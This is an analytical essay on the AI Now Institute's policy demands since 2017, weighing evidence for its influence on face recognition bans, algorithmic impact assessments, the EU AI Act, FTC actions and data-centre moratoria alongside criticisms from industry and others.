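# The AI Now Institute's influence on AI policy and the criticisms of its record

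## What AI Now is, what it has asked for, and how its influence can be judged

The AI Now Institute (AI Now) is a research and advocacy organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. It grew out of a symposium on the near-term effects of AI, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy organised in July 2016. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker led the symposium and launched the institute at New York University in November 2017. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are now its co-executive directors. Like Whittaker, both advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, in 2021 and 2022. Whittaker remains chief advisor.

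AI Now works through reports, letters, testimony and alliances with other groups. It does not pass laws or bring enforcement cases itself, so it shares the credit for almost anything it helps bring about. Judging its influence requires knowing what it asked for and when, because its demands have changed considerably.

### From black boxes to data centres

The first recommendation in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) was that government agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems, meaning software whose workings outsiders cannot examine. In a press release on 18 October 2017, the institute said that validation, auditing or public review would make such systems accountable. AI Now therefore initially favoured auditing. In April 2018 it added a detailed procedure called the algorithmic impact assessment, in which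 the public reviews an automated system's likely effects before an agency uses it.

AI Now's position on two other technologies, face recognition and emotion recognition, hardened within about a year. Face recognition software identifies or verifies a person from an image of the face. Emotion recognition software, which AI Now calls affect recognition, claims to infer feelings, character or mental state from the face, voice or body. In December 2018, the AI Now Institute's *Let's begin with better regulation, protecting workers* (2018) made ten recommendations, which included "stringent regulation" of both technologies, with a right for communities to refuse them, but did not call for a ban. The first recommendation in the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) was to ban emotion recognition in important decisions, such as hiring, insurance pricing and the assessment of patients'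 pain.

By 2023 the AI Now Institute had shifted its focus from particular uses of AI to the companies behind them. *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) has chapters on large AI models and on the data advantages of the biggest companies. The Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argued that people should debate whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

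With *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute also changed its audience. It still proposed regulation in the report's road map, but it put much of its hope in grassroots opposition through worker organising, local campaigns against data centres, and alliances with environmental and utility-reform groups. Some of those campaigns were under way before the road map appeared. In October 2024, the Indiana group Citizens Action Coalition called for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on building the largest data centres.

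These shifts complicate any claim that AI Now influenced a law. Over nine years it has wanted enough different things that a law will nearly always match one of them, so the law has to match what AI Now wanted at the time. For example, a 2023 law that relied on audits would fit AI Now's position in 2017 better than its position in 2023.

### How an algorithmic impact assessment works

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, borrowed from environmental law, under which US federal agencies must study a project's effects on the human environment. They also credited the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who had proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing a year earlier. Their version runs in this order:

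1. Before it commits to a system, the agency publishes its own definition of "automated decision system".
2. It discloses each system it uses or plans to use, with the purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, talks to those communities, and explains how it will deal with the problems.
4. It publishes a plan that gives outside researchers access once the system is running, for instance within six months.
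5. The public comments. If the agency ignores serious concerns or hides a system, people can go to an oversight body or directly to court.
6. The agency repeats the exercise on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

Much depends on how the first step defines the software to be assessed. If the definition is too broad, the agency has to assess routine software such as spell-checkers, but if it covers only software that profiles individuals, it misses policing tools that forecast crime by place. Trade secrecy is another obstacle, and Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to make vendors waive it, at least for information about testing and unequal effects.

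They also wanted the review to apply no matter how an agency acquired its software. Their example was New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform for free, which made the system less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists exposed the arrangement.

Reisman and colleagues thought the scheme could fail if agencies treated it as a box to tick, so they added the right of challenge. They thought it could also fail if outside auditing became "an unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, so they suggested public money for it. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a scholar made the more basic objection that many harms from algorithms are not foreseeable, so an assessment made in advance will miss them. Continuing research access and regular renewal partly answer this objection, but they help only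 after the system has begun to affect people.

Canada's federal government took up a tool of the same name. Corriveau described its design in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* while he was a special adviser on AI at the Treasury Board Secretariat. Officials fill in an electronic questionnaire about what a system does, how much discretion the decision involves and whether people can complain. Each answer adds or removes risk under five headings to produce an impact level from 1 to 4, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Scoring was the hardest part, and the team thought neither of the two methods it had built was optimal.

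The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the assessment and release the results before a system goes into production. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) dates the requirement to April 2019 and lists the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the veterans' department among the bodies that have carried out assessments.

It is unclear how much of this is AI Now's doing. Two of Corriveau's three goals, building officials' capacity to evaluate systems and opening those systems to outside review, closely resemble goals that Reisman and colleagues had set. But Corriveau does not mention AI Now, and his outline has no stage for the public to contest a system's adoption, a safeguard that Reisman and colleagues had added against box-ticking. The scholarly paper *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* cites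 both Selbst and Reisman and colleagues for the general idea, and describes the Canadian form as a checklist. This is good evidence that AI Now helped spread the concept among researchers, but weak evidence about what influenced officials in Ottawa.

### Why AI Now turned against audits

An audit is narrower than an impact assessment. An auditor tests a system, or inspects its data and documentation, for faults such as bias. The 2018 framework allowed for audits by giving researchers access, but it also included public notice, comment and a right of challenge, and most of the process took place before the agency committed to using the system.

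The AI Now Institute argued in its 2023 report that audits had become a substitute for firmer rules. Its first complaint was that nobody had agreed on what auditors should look for. The EU's online platform law, the Digital Services Act, tells companies to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase vague enough to let an auditor focus on whatever threatens the company least. It also objected that researchers and affected communities have to find the harms, though they have the least money to do so, and that an audit can establish how well a system performs without anyone asking whether it should exist. AI Now thought it telling that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others had launched their own auditing tools while the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that binding rules were premature.

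The chapter exempts some kinds of scrutiny from its criticism. AI Now praised audits by journalists and independent researchers, and it preferred inspections in which a regulator checks a company against a clear legal standard, such as the British investigation of the face recognition company Clearview AI. Myers West criticized audits more bluntly when Senator Chuck Schumer was preparing AI legislation, calling his apparent emphasis on them "a fairly weak foundation" in remarks that AI Now reproduces.

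The 2023 chapter also groups impact assessments with audits and data access as procedural measures that companies can absorb as a cost of doing business, though most of its detailed criticism concerns audits. This looks more like a stronger version of earlier doubts than a reversal, since the worries about box-ticking and unpaid work were already present in 2018. The criticism is harder to reconcile with the October 2017 press release, under which auditing alone would have counted as accountability.

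### Three grades of influence

Claims about AI Now's influence come in three strengths, and each needs different evidence.

*Same direction* means that a policy matched AI Now's advice. Dated copies of the advice and the policy are enough to show this if the advice came before the policy's first draft. A match on an unusual detail is stronger evidence than a shared opinion, because many groups may hold the same opinion.

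*Documented part* means that records show AI Now's input: a citation in an official paper, testimony, a written submission, or a staff member's seat on the body that did the work. Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. A letter on file proves that officials received advice, but not that they used it. A citation shows that somebody knew the work, but officials can also cite a report to justify a decision they have already made.

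AI Now played a *decisive part* if the result would probably have been different without it. The best evidence is a drafting record showing that the text changed after AI Now intervened, along with accounts from other participants, especially officials or opponents who have no reason to flatter the institute. Anyone making this claim also has to say who else was asking for the same thing. AI Now's own description of its work as "discourse-shaping" is not sufficient evidence.

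New York City's law on automated decisions shows that matching dates prove little about influence, even when they suggest cause and effect. On 18 October 2017, AI Now, which is based in the city, called for public agencies to stop using black-box systems. On 11 December, the city council voted to create the first task force in the United States on government use of automated decision systems.

The New York City Council's file on *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) is evidence against that reading. Council member James Vacca had introduced the bill on 24 August, and a committee held a hearing on it two days before AI Now's report came out. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history of the affair that AI Now itself published, Vacca introduced the bill because he could not answer his constituents' questions about the results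 of city algorithms.

The bill became weaker after the report came out. Vacca's original text would have forced agencies to publish their source code. Technology companies objected that they might have to reveal proprietary information, and some policy experts warned of security risks and of people gaming the benefits system (InfoQ, 2018). In December the committee replaced the requirement with the task force. The city may also have influenced the institute, since Reisman and colleagues used New York's purchasing process as their model because the city was already studying the problem.

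Staff lists can also mislead. Rashida Richardson, who edited *Confronting Black Boxes* for AI Now, testified at the October 2017 hearing, but on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union, her employer at the time.

AI Now's role is much better documented after the vote. In January 2018 Cahn, Narayanan and colleagues wrote to the mayor about who should sit on the task force. Crawford, Whittaker and two others from AI Now were among the signatories, and Whittaker became a member of the task force. The AI Now Institute (2019) also lists itself among the senders of a letter of recommendations to the task force in August 2018. AI Now's involvement is clearly documented, but it was not decisive. The law obliged nobody to follow the task force's recommendations, and AI Now and its allies were unhappy enough with the process to prepare their own account of its "missteps and missed opportunities"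 before the official report appeared in November 2019.

Four groups disagree about the rest of the record. AI Now's supporters say it helped bring limits on face and emotion recognition, and the question of corporate power, into law and public debate. Industry and its allies object to AI Now's access to the FTC, dispute the accuracy of some of its claims, and argue that the bans it favours have drawbacks it does not take into account. AI safety researchers, who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control, think AI Now wrongly treats those risks as a distraction from present harms. Other scholars question how it frames its subject and whether its evidence and methods support its conclusions.

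## The case that AI Now changed policy and public debate

AI Now's supporters can make a good case for its influence from the timing of its recommendations. In December 2018 the institute said that communities should have a right to refuse face recognition, and five months later San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using it. In 2019 AI Now called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans the technology in workplaces and schools. In April 2023 AI Now urged European lawmakers not to exclude general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, and the final law covers it. AI Now turned to data centres in 2025, and in 2026 New York became the first state to halt the largest projects. On this view, a small institute that was early on four questions probably influenced at least some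 of the results.

The dates are right, but they show only that policy moved in the same direction as the advice. The evidence of influence beyond that is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### Face recognition bans in American cities

San Francisco's ban is the hardest to credit to AI Now. Supervisor Aaron Peskin wrote the ordinance, and 25 groups backed it in a letter to the city's legislators, the ACLU of Northern California's *SUPPORT for the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance* (2019). The signatories ranged from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, to the Tenth Amendment Center, but did not include AI Now. They relied on research from outside AI Now, including a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru and a test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to booking photos. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board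 of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* also doesn't list AI Now in the coalition. A later survey of disputes over AI systems, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), attributes the ban to research on the technology's risks and to EFF's advocacy. The ban also went further than AI Now's advice at the time, which was to regulate face recognition stringently.

Elsewhere, other people wrote the restrictions on facial recognition, for their own reasons. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission wrote that city's ban, according to VentureBeat's *A growing chorus of experts agrees facial recognition systems must be regulated*. The ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed Somerville's ban, according to the ACLU's *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City to Ban Government Use*. Virginia's legislators restricted local police use of the technology after two departments had used Clearview AI's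 software without telling city leaders, CPO Magazine reported. In November 2019, EFF began a national campaign with community groups to spread the bans (EFF 2019).

Whittaker (2020) presented AI Now's position to the House Oversight Committee on 15 January 2020 in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*. She asked for a moratorium on the use of face recognition by governments and companies in areas such as policing, education and employment until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules existed. She also asked for the emotion recognition ban. Greater accuracy would not be enough, she argued, because police, landlords and employers would still use the software on people with less power than themselves.

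Whittaker credited the city bans to community groups, telling the committee that their "grassroots work led to a number of bans and moratoria", and held up the cities as an example for the federal government. Because she co-founded AI Now, her account is strong evidence against giving the institute the main credit. Congress did not adopt the moratorium. Senator Markey introduced a new bill against government face surveillance in September 2026, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*.

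In 2020 Portland, Oregon, barred both private businesses and city bureaus from using face recognition. Covering both was a distinctive part of AI Now's position, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence. Whittaker had already mentioned Portland's plan in her testimony, and the City of Portland names the offices of Mayor Ted Wheeler and Commissioner Jo Ann Hardesty as the leaders of the work. *Regulating Biometrics*, a collection of case studies that Kak edited for AI Now, came out in September 2020, too late to inform the laws in San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Brookline and Boston, though it could inform later ones. The evidence shows that the city bans moved in the direction AI Now favored, but not that AI Now caused them.

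### The Brooklyn tenants

AI Now had a documented role in a smaller dispute over face recognition at Atlantic Plaza Towers, two rent-stabilised buildings in Brooklyn. In July 2018 the landlord asked the state housing agency for permission to install a face recognition entry system called StoneLock. The tenants learned of the request from the agency that autumn, and hundreds wrote to object.

On 1 May 2019 more than 130 tenants filed a formal opposition through their lawyers, summarised in Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application* (2019). They said the buildings already had cameras, a guard and key fobs, and that the software might lock out residents it failed to recognise, in buildings where 90% of tenants were people of color and 80% were women. They also argued that requiring biometric data changed the terms of their leases, which rent-stabilisation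 law does not allow.

Rashida Richardson wrote a supporting letter for AI Now. Whittaker later cited the letter when she told Congress that StoneLock's maker had claimed its system was free of racial and gender bias, but had never submitted evidence or opened the system to testing. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the academic Christopher Gilliard, and Buolamwini with other AI researchers also sent letters. The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019) reported that the landlord dropped the plan that November.

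The letters seem to have helped somewhat. In *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition*, the tenant leader Moran (2020) wrote that it had helped to have data scientists and analysts explain the technology's errors. But NYCLU (2024) credits the tenants' advocacy, even though it had written a letter of its own. The tenants had been organising for months before AI Now wrote, and they had lawyers and other expert support, so they would probably have won without AI Now's help.

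### How many bans survive

Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 city bans on police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that some legislators then changed their minds after crime rose and developers lobbied harder.

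New Orleans repealed its ban in July 2022. Reuters found that homicide reports over the previous two years had been 67% higher than in the two years before, and the police superintendent said his officers needed the technology. The council kept some limits, requiring a superior to approve each request and allowing officers to use the software only for certain serious crimes. Virginia ended its prohibition the same month and replaced it with guidelines that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes as mostly subjective. Vermont had already made an exception for investigations of child sex crimes. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired in 2023, and the state now has no equivalent rule, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of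 facial recognition*.

San Francisco still has its ban, but police have evaded it by asking outside agencies to run at least five face searches, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Secure Justice, one of the groups behind the 2019 letter, is suing the city for violating the ban. In March 2024 voters also passed Proposition E, which loosened the city's wider surveillance rules. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) concludes that the ban is now ineffective. That may be too strong, since five known searches don't establish routine use. But a former district attorney has said that police use the technology without admitting it, and if so, the real number of searches is unknown.

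Milwaukee's police chief banned face recognition in February 2026, pending a formal policy, less than a day after more than 60 residents attended a hearing on it. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes hours of hostile testimony and a long fight over records by the ACLU of Wisconsin. In May 2026, Syracuse's lawmakers voted unanimously to bar businesses from using biometric surveillance, according to IBIA's *Speed Read*, an industry newsletter.

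Trackers count different things, so any total for 2026 is an estimate. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with face recognition laws as of December 2025, including laws that set conditions on use without banning it. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) counts 15 states that limit police use. Allowing for the repeals, around twenty local bans are probably still in force.

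### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition in only some of the decisions where AI Now wanted it banned. It prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. It therefore protects job applicants and students. The ban does not cover insurance pricing, which AI Now had also named, or the detection of pain, which the Act's preamble treats as a physical state rather than an emotion. In one respect the Act is stricter than AI Now's demand, because at work and in school the ban applies even if no important decision depends on the result.

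That prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. In other settings, emotion recognition is generally legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The drafting history suggests that the ban on emotion recognition came from European institutions. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no ban. It mainly required operators to tell people about the technology's use, with stricter rules for police and border authorities. Two months later the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a ban, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. In November 2021 more than 100 civil society groups, including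 European Digital Rights and Access Now, also called for a ban. The European Parliament's June 2023 version banned emotion recognition in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, but the bans for policing and border control were dropped in negotiations with the member states.

AI Now published its demand about 18 months before the data protection authorities published theirs, so it may have influenced some of these people. But the medical exception is closer to the authorities' proposal, because AI Now specifically objected to using the technology on patients. Without a citation or a drafter's account that connects them, this is another case where policy moved in the same direction as AI Now's demand but can't be attributed to it.

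AI Now's role in the argument over general-purpose AI is easier to document. On 13 April 2023 it published a policy brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks*, which opposed excluding such models from the Act. AI Now argued that the companies developing these models should be accountable for their data and design choices, instead of leaving all responsibility to those who build applications on them, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not release a developer from responsibility.

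This last point addressed a weakness in the text the member states had agreed on in December 2022, which covered general-purpose AI but exempted a developer whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses. The final Act has no such exemption from its main duties for these models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

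The result is close to what AI Now wanted, although companies still do much of the evaluation themselves, and the brief had warned against superficial box-ticking. AI Now's documented role was limited to giving specific and timely advice, and it was hardly decisive. The member states had included general-purpose AI four months before the brief, and the Future of Life Institute, which concentrates on extreme risks, had been lobbying for its inclusion since 2021. When France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct in November 2023, Parliament's negotiators held out for binding rules.

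### Data centres

AI Now's recent work on data centres is closer to campaigning. It has published a policy toolkit for people who want state and local governments to restrict the centres, and it has helped pressure New York's governor, Kathy Hochul.

In 2026 New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Governor Hochul issued a narrower executive order instead of signing the bill immediately. The order pauses new projects that use more than 50 megawatts until the state's Department of Public Service has reviewed the environmental impact of very large data centres. The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and set renewable energy and labour standards for data centres above 5 megawatts. The bill's supporters also want a statute because a later governor could cancel the order.

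On 19 October 2026, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a "People's AI Assembly" in Manhattan, which drew a queue around the block. On stage, the actress Ilana Glazer asked Mayor Zohran Mamdani whether he would push Hochul to sign the bill, and he said yes (Yildirim, 2026, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*). AI Now therefore has a documented part in the campaign for the governor's signature. The assembly did not lead to the bill or the order, since both came first, and a mayor cannot sign state laws. Crediting AI Now with the bill itself would require evidence that the bill's drafters used the toolkit or consulted the institute. Local groups had also been making similar demands for some time, including Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition in 2024.

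Mamdani told the same audience that a Norwegian ban had inspired his city's one-year restrictions on generative AI in schools. If someone who worked on the data centre bill publicly credited AI Now in the same way, that would settle much of the question.

The main objection to moratoria is that they would help China. President Trump has called opposition to data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China, and others who share his view argue that any slowdown would make American companies lose their lead. Mamdani replied that talk of an arms race pushes human concerns aside. In that reply, he disputed how much the race should matter, but not whether a moratorium would slow the American side.

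A more direct reply is that New York's order is temporary, covers one state and exempts smaller projects, so companies can build elsewhere. But some of the environmental harm would then move with the projects, which limits what the moratorium can achieve. If many states followed New York, companies would have fewer places to build, and the objection about China would be stronger.

The fight has since moved to Congress. The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), published on 13 November, opposes the federal bill, known as BAAJA, and calls it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. AI Now also objects that the bill would override the few powers that state, local and tribal authorities have over the companies, and would speed up construction in return for "token ratepayer protections". If AI Now is right that the bill would override those powers, it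 could undo the kind of local victory AI Now has been working for. The statement shows where AI Now stands, but it is too early to tell whether it has had any effect.

### Congress, the press and the public

AI Now regularly testifies before legislators. Since Whittaker's appearance in 2020, Myers West has testified to the Senate on algorithms and competition, in December 2023, and senior fellow Katie Wells addressed a House subcommittee on workforce protections in June 2026. Its staff have also spoken to city council committees in New York and Philadelphia.

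AI Now had less access when Senator Chuck Schumer began preparing broad AI legislation. His first closed-door forum, on 13 September 2023, brought together the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta with union leaders, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. Nobody represented AI Now, though Deborah Raji, a co-author of its 2019 report, attended as a Berkeley researcher. Congress was still willing to listen to AI Now on competition, and Myers West testified before the Senate three months later.

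Journalists often quote AI Now's directors, and its argument about corporate power now has a large audience. At the People's AI Assembly, the crowd booed a video of technology executives. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC while Kak and Myers West advised it, spoke there. Yet Yildirim cites surveys in which hostility to data centres had already grown across the country in the year before the assembly. AI Now had been criticising technology companies' power since at least 2023, and opinion moved in its direction, but nobody has separated its effect from that of local campaigns or people's own experience of AI.

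Kak, who has spent years advising governments, has been cautious about what policy work can do. In an interview about *Artificial Power*, which the AI Now Institute reproduces in part, she said that her organisation had been "quite focused" on government policy, but that this would not succeed unless people built power from below. She wanted the public to see AI as something that affects "people's material lives". Her view fits what happened in Brooklyn, where the tenants had organised before AI Now wrote its letter.

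## The case from industry and its allies: access to the FTC, accuracy and the cost of bans

AI Now has had closer access to the FTC than to any legislature. Critics in the conservative press say this access gave an advocacy group too much influence over law enforcement. Industry groups and free-market writers argue that face recognition is more accurate than campaigners admit, that software can reduce human bias in hiring, and that bans and strict rules hold back useful technology. Many of them are responding to AI Now's allies or the FTC and never mention AI Now, so their arguments count against the institute only where it shares the position they criticize.

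### The advisers

On 19 November 2021 Khan appointed Whittaker, Kak and Myers West, who all came directly from AI Now, as senior advisers on AI. The FTC said they would join an "informal AI Strategy Group" with Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham University law professor. The group would work with the agency's technologists and policy staff and advise on emerging technology. Khan said the agency's law enforcement and policy work had to keep up with the market, but the announcement did not assign the advisers to any cases. *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (Bloomberg Law, 2021) took the hires as a likely sign that the agency would pay more attention to technologies such as face recognition.

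Fox News reported in 2023 that at least five people from AI Now had advised the agency, including everyone on AI Now's team page at the time. The other two were Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur. It also reported that Kak and Myers West's job descriptions did not include enforcement when the FTC first hired them, but that the agency rewrote them in August 2022 to include "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters". Fox News also pointed to the timing of an April 2023 AI Now report, which called for stricter regulation of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify someone. The FTC adopted a policy statement on the subject about a month later.

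The FTC's pages confirm part of this. Its 2021 announcement names three of the five. *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, the February 2023 post that launched the agency's Office of Technology, has a footnote thanking Mathur and 20 other colleagues, including Rashida Richardson, for reviewing it. That supports Fox News's claim that the FTC had credited people from AI Now, though reviewing a post is a small contribution. Calcaño's role and the change to the job descriptions rest on Fox News's reporting alone.

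Fox News also said the FTC credited people from AI Now in a 2022 report to Congress. This is probably *Combatting Online Harms through Innovation*, which warned against relying on AI to solve problems online. Commissioner Noah Phillips had almost the opposite complaint about it. He said the agency had failed to consult outside experts even though Congress had asked it to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022).

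### What the timing shows

The short gap between AI Now's report and the biometrics statement is weak evidence of influence. Biometric Update's *US FTC posts 6-point biometrics policy to protect consumers* dates the idea of a formal policy to the summer of 2022, well before the report came out. The FTC had also finalised a face recognition settlement with a photo app developer in May 2021, before it hired the advisers. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved the statement, was himself an expert on face recognition. The agency's press release, which a privacy blog reposted as *FTC warns about misuses of biometric information and harm to consumers*, credits two staff members, Robin Wetherill and Amanda Koulousias, neither of whom is on Fox News's list.

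Fox News added that in the same month the FTC began developing rules on AI data collection and "algorithmic decision-making". But the agency had announced in August 2022 that it was exploring rules on commercial surveillance.

These earlier dates make AI Now's report less important, but the advisers could still have influenced the biometrics policy from inside the FTC. Kak and Myers West had left by April 2023 but were probably still there in the summer of 2022. Only drafts, emails or colleagues' accounts could settle whether they influenced it. People from AI Now had a documented part in the FTC's work on AI in general, but the biometrics statement is only known to have moved in the same direction as AI Now's advice.

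Defenders of the hires reply that government agencies routinely bring in outside experts, many of them from industry. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group that Fox News accused of similar ties, told the outlet it was glad the FTC was hiring professionals and "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists".

Senator Ted Cruz supplied some evidence for this reply in a letter to Khan on 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked her to list everyone working at the FTC through programmes that let outside organisations lend staff to the government. His examples of outside influence on federal AI policy included a former OpenAI researcher at the government's AI Safety Institute, a National Security Council official who had worked at Google DeepMind, and fellows whose salaries the Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz paid. Cruz does not name AI Now, and his main worry,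 that large AI companies were shaping policy from within, is close to AI Now's own.

A common practice can still give one side an advantage, and AI Now has publicized its access. It calls the appointments "a significant opportunity for impact" and reproduces press coverage that presented the April 2023 report as a glimpse of how regulators might respond to the AI boom. Critics can fairly ask what came of that access.

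### Which FTC actions still stand

Three FTC actions under Khan match AI Now's agenda, but the commission's membership has since changed. President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could. Only two commissioners remain, both Republicans, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

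The earliest of these actions was the *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*, in which Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya warned companies that misusing biometric data could break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. The statement raises concerns about privacy, data security, and bias and discrimination, according to Hunton's *FTC issues policy statement on biometric information*. The law firm Wiley, in *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority*, found that the statement built on earlier cases but added new and fairly prescriptive steps for companies. It was much milder than what AI Now wanted, because it bans no use of the technology outright.

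The FTC's page for its biometrics statement carried no withdrawal notice in January 2026. The agency has rescinded at least one other Biden-era policy statement, on health apps, as CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reported, so this one may not last. In August 2026 the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* ruled out bringing any discrimination claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, on which the biometrics statement relies. The biometrics statement's warnings about privacy, security and deception still have a legal basis, but the agency now says it has no power to enforce the warning about discrimination as such.

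In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the company had used the software in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy, and that the software produced thousands of false matches. Employees acting on those matches followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian areas than in plurality-White ones. The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which had ended more than three years earlier, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial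 recognition*.

The Rite Aid order still appears to be in force. When the FTC adopted its new policy on discrimination, it loosened three earlier settlements, all with car dealers, and did not list Rite Aid's. Race was only one part of the complaint, so the agency could probably bring most of the same case today by arguing that Rite Aid failed to test or control a system that harmed its customers. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, so the order may matter more as a precedent than as a limit on Rite Aid. There is no record of AI Now's involvement, but Wetherill, who had worked on the biometrics statement, was one of the principal attorneys.

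The FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships is closest to AI Now's interest in corporate power. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide information about three multibillion-dollar investments. A year later its staff reported that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to develop AI. The inquiry imposed no duties on the companies, so there is little to repeal. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration, and Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called it a "nothing-burger".

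The agency's Republicans were critical of the report but accepted some of its findings. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could be "a driving force for innovation". He thought the section on "areas to watch" was speculation and should be read "with tremendous skepticism", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*. But he also joined a statement by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products. AI Now's concern about those companies therefore has some support among Republicans, even if its remedies do not.

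### Accuracy and human bias

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that campaigners have misled the public about the accuracy of face recognition. Its *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* criticized the ACLU, which in 2019 had compared photographs of California legislators with a database of mugshots. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, replied that federal tests had consistently found the technology highly accurate, and that it was now better than people at identifying faces.

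Castro's most specific complaint was about the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the software reports a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches. In 2018 the ACLU tested the software on members of Congress with the threshold set at 80%, and supporters of San Francisco's ban later cited that test. Castro said that the ACLU should have used 99%, and that Amazon had repeatedly told customers to use high thresholds for sensitive purposes such as policing. He also said that the ACLU appeared to have used the same method again in 2019, and accused it of refusing to share its data.

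This is a good objection about how well the software can perform when people use it properly, but it is less persuasive about how the software performs in a shop or police station, where staff may ignore the recommended settings. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used low-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones and had no procedure for tracking false matches. Castro also gave no error rates from the federal tests, so his statement does not show how much worse the software performs when people use it badly.

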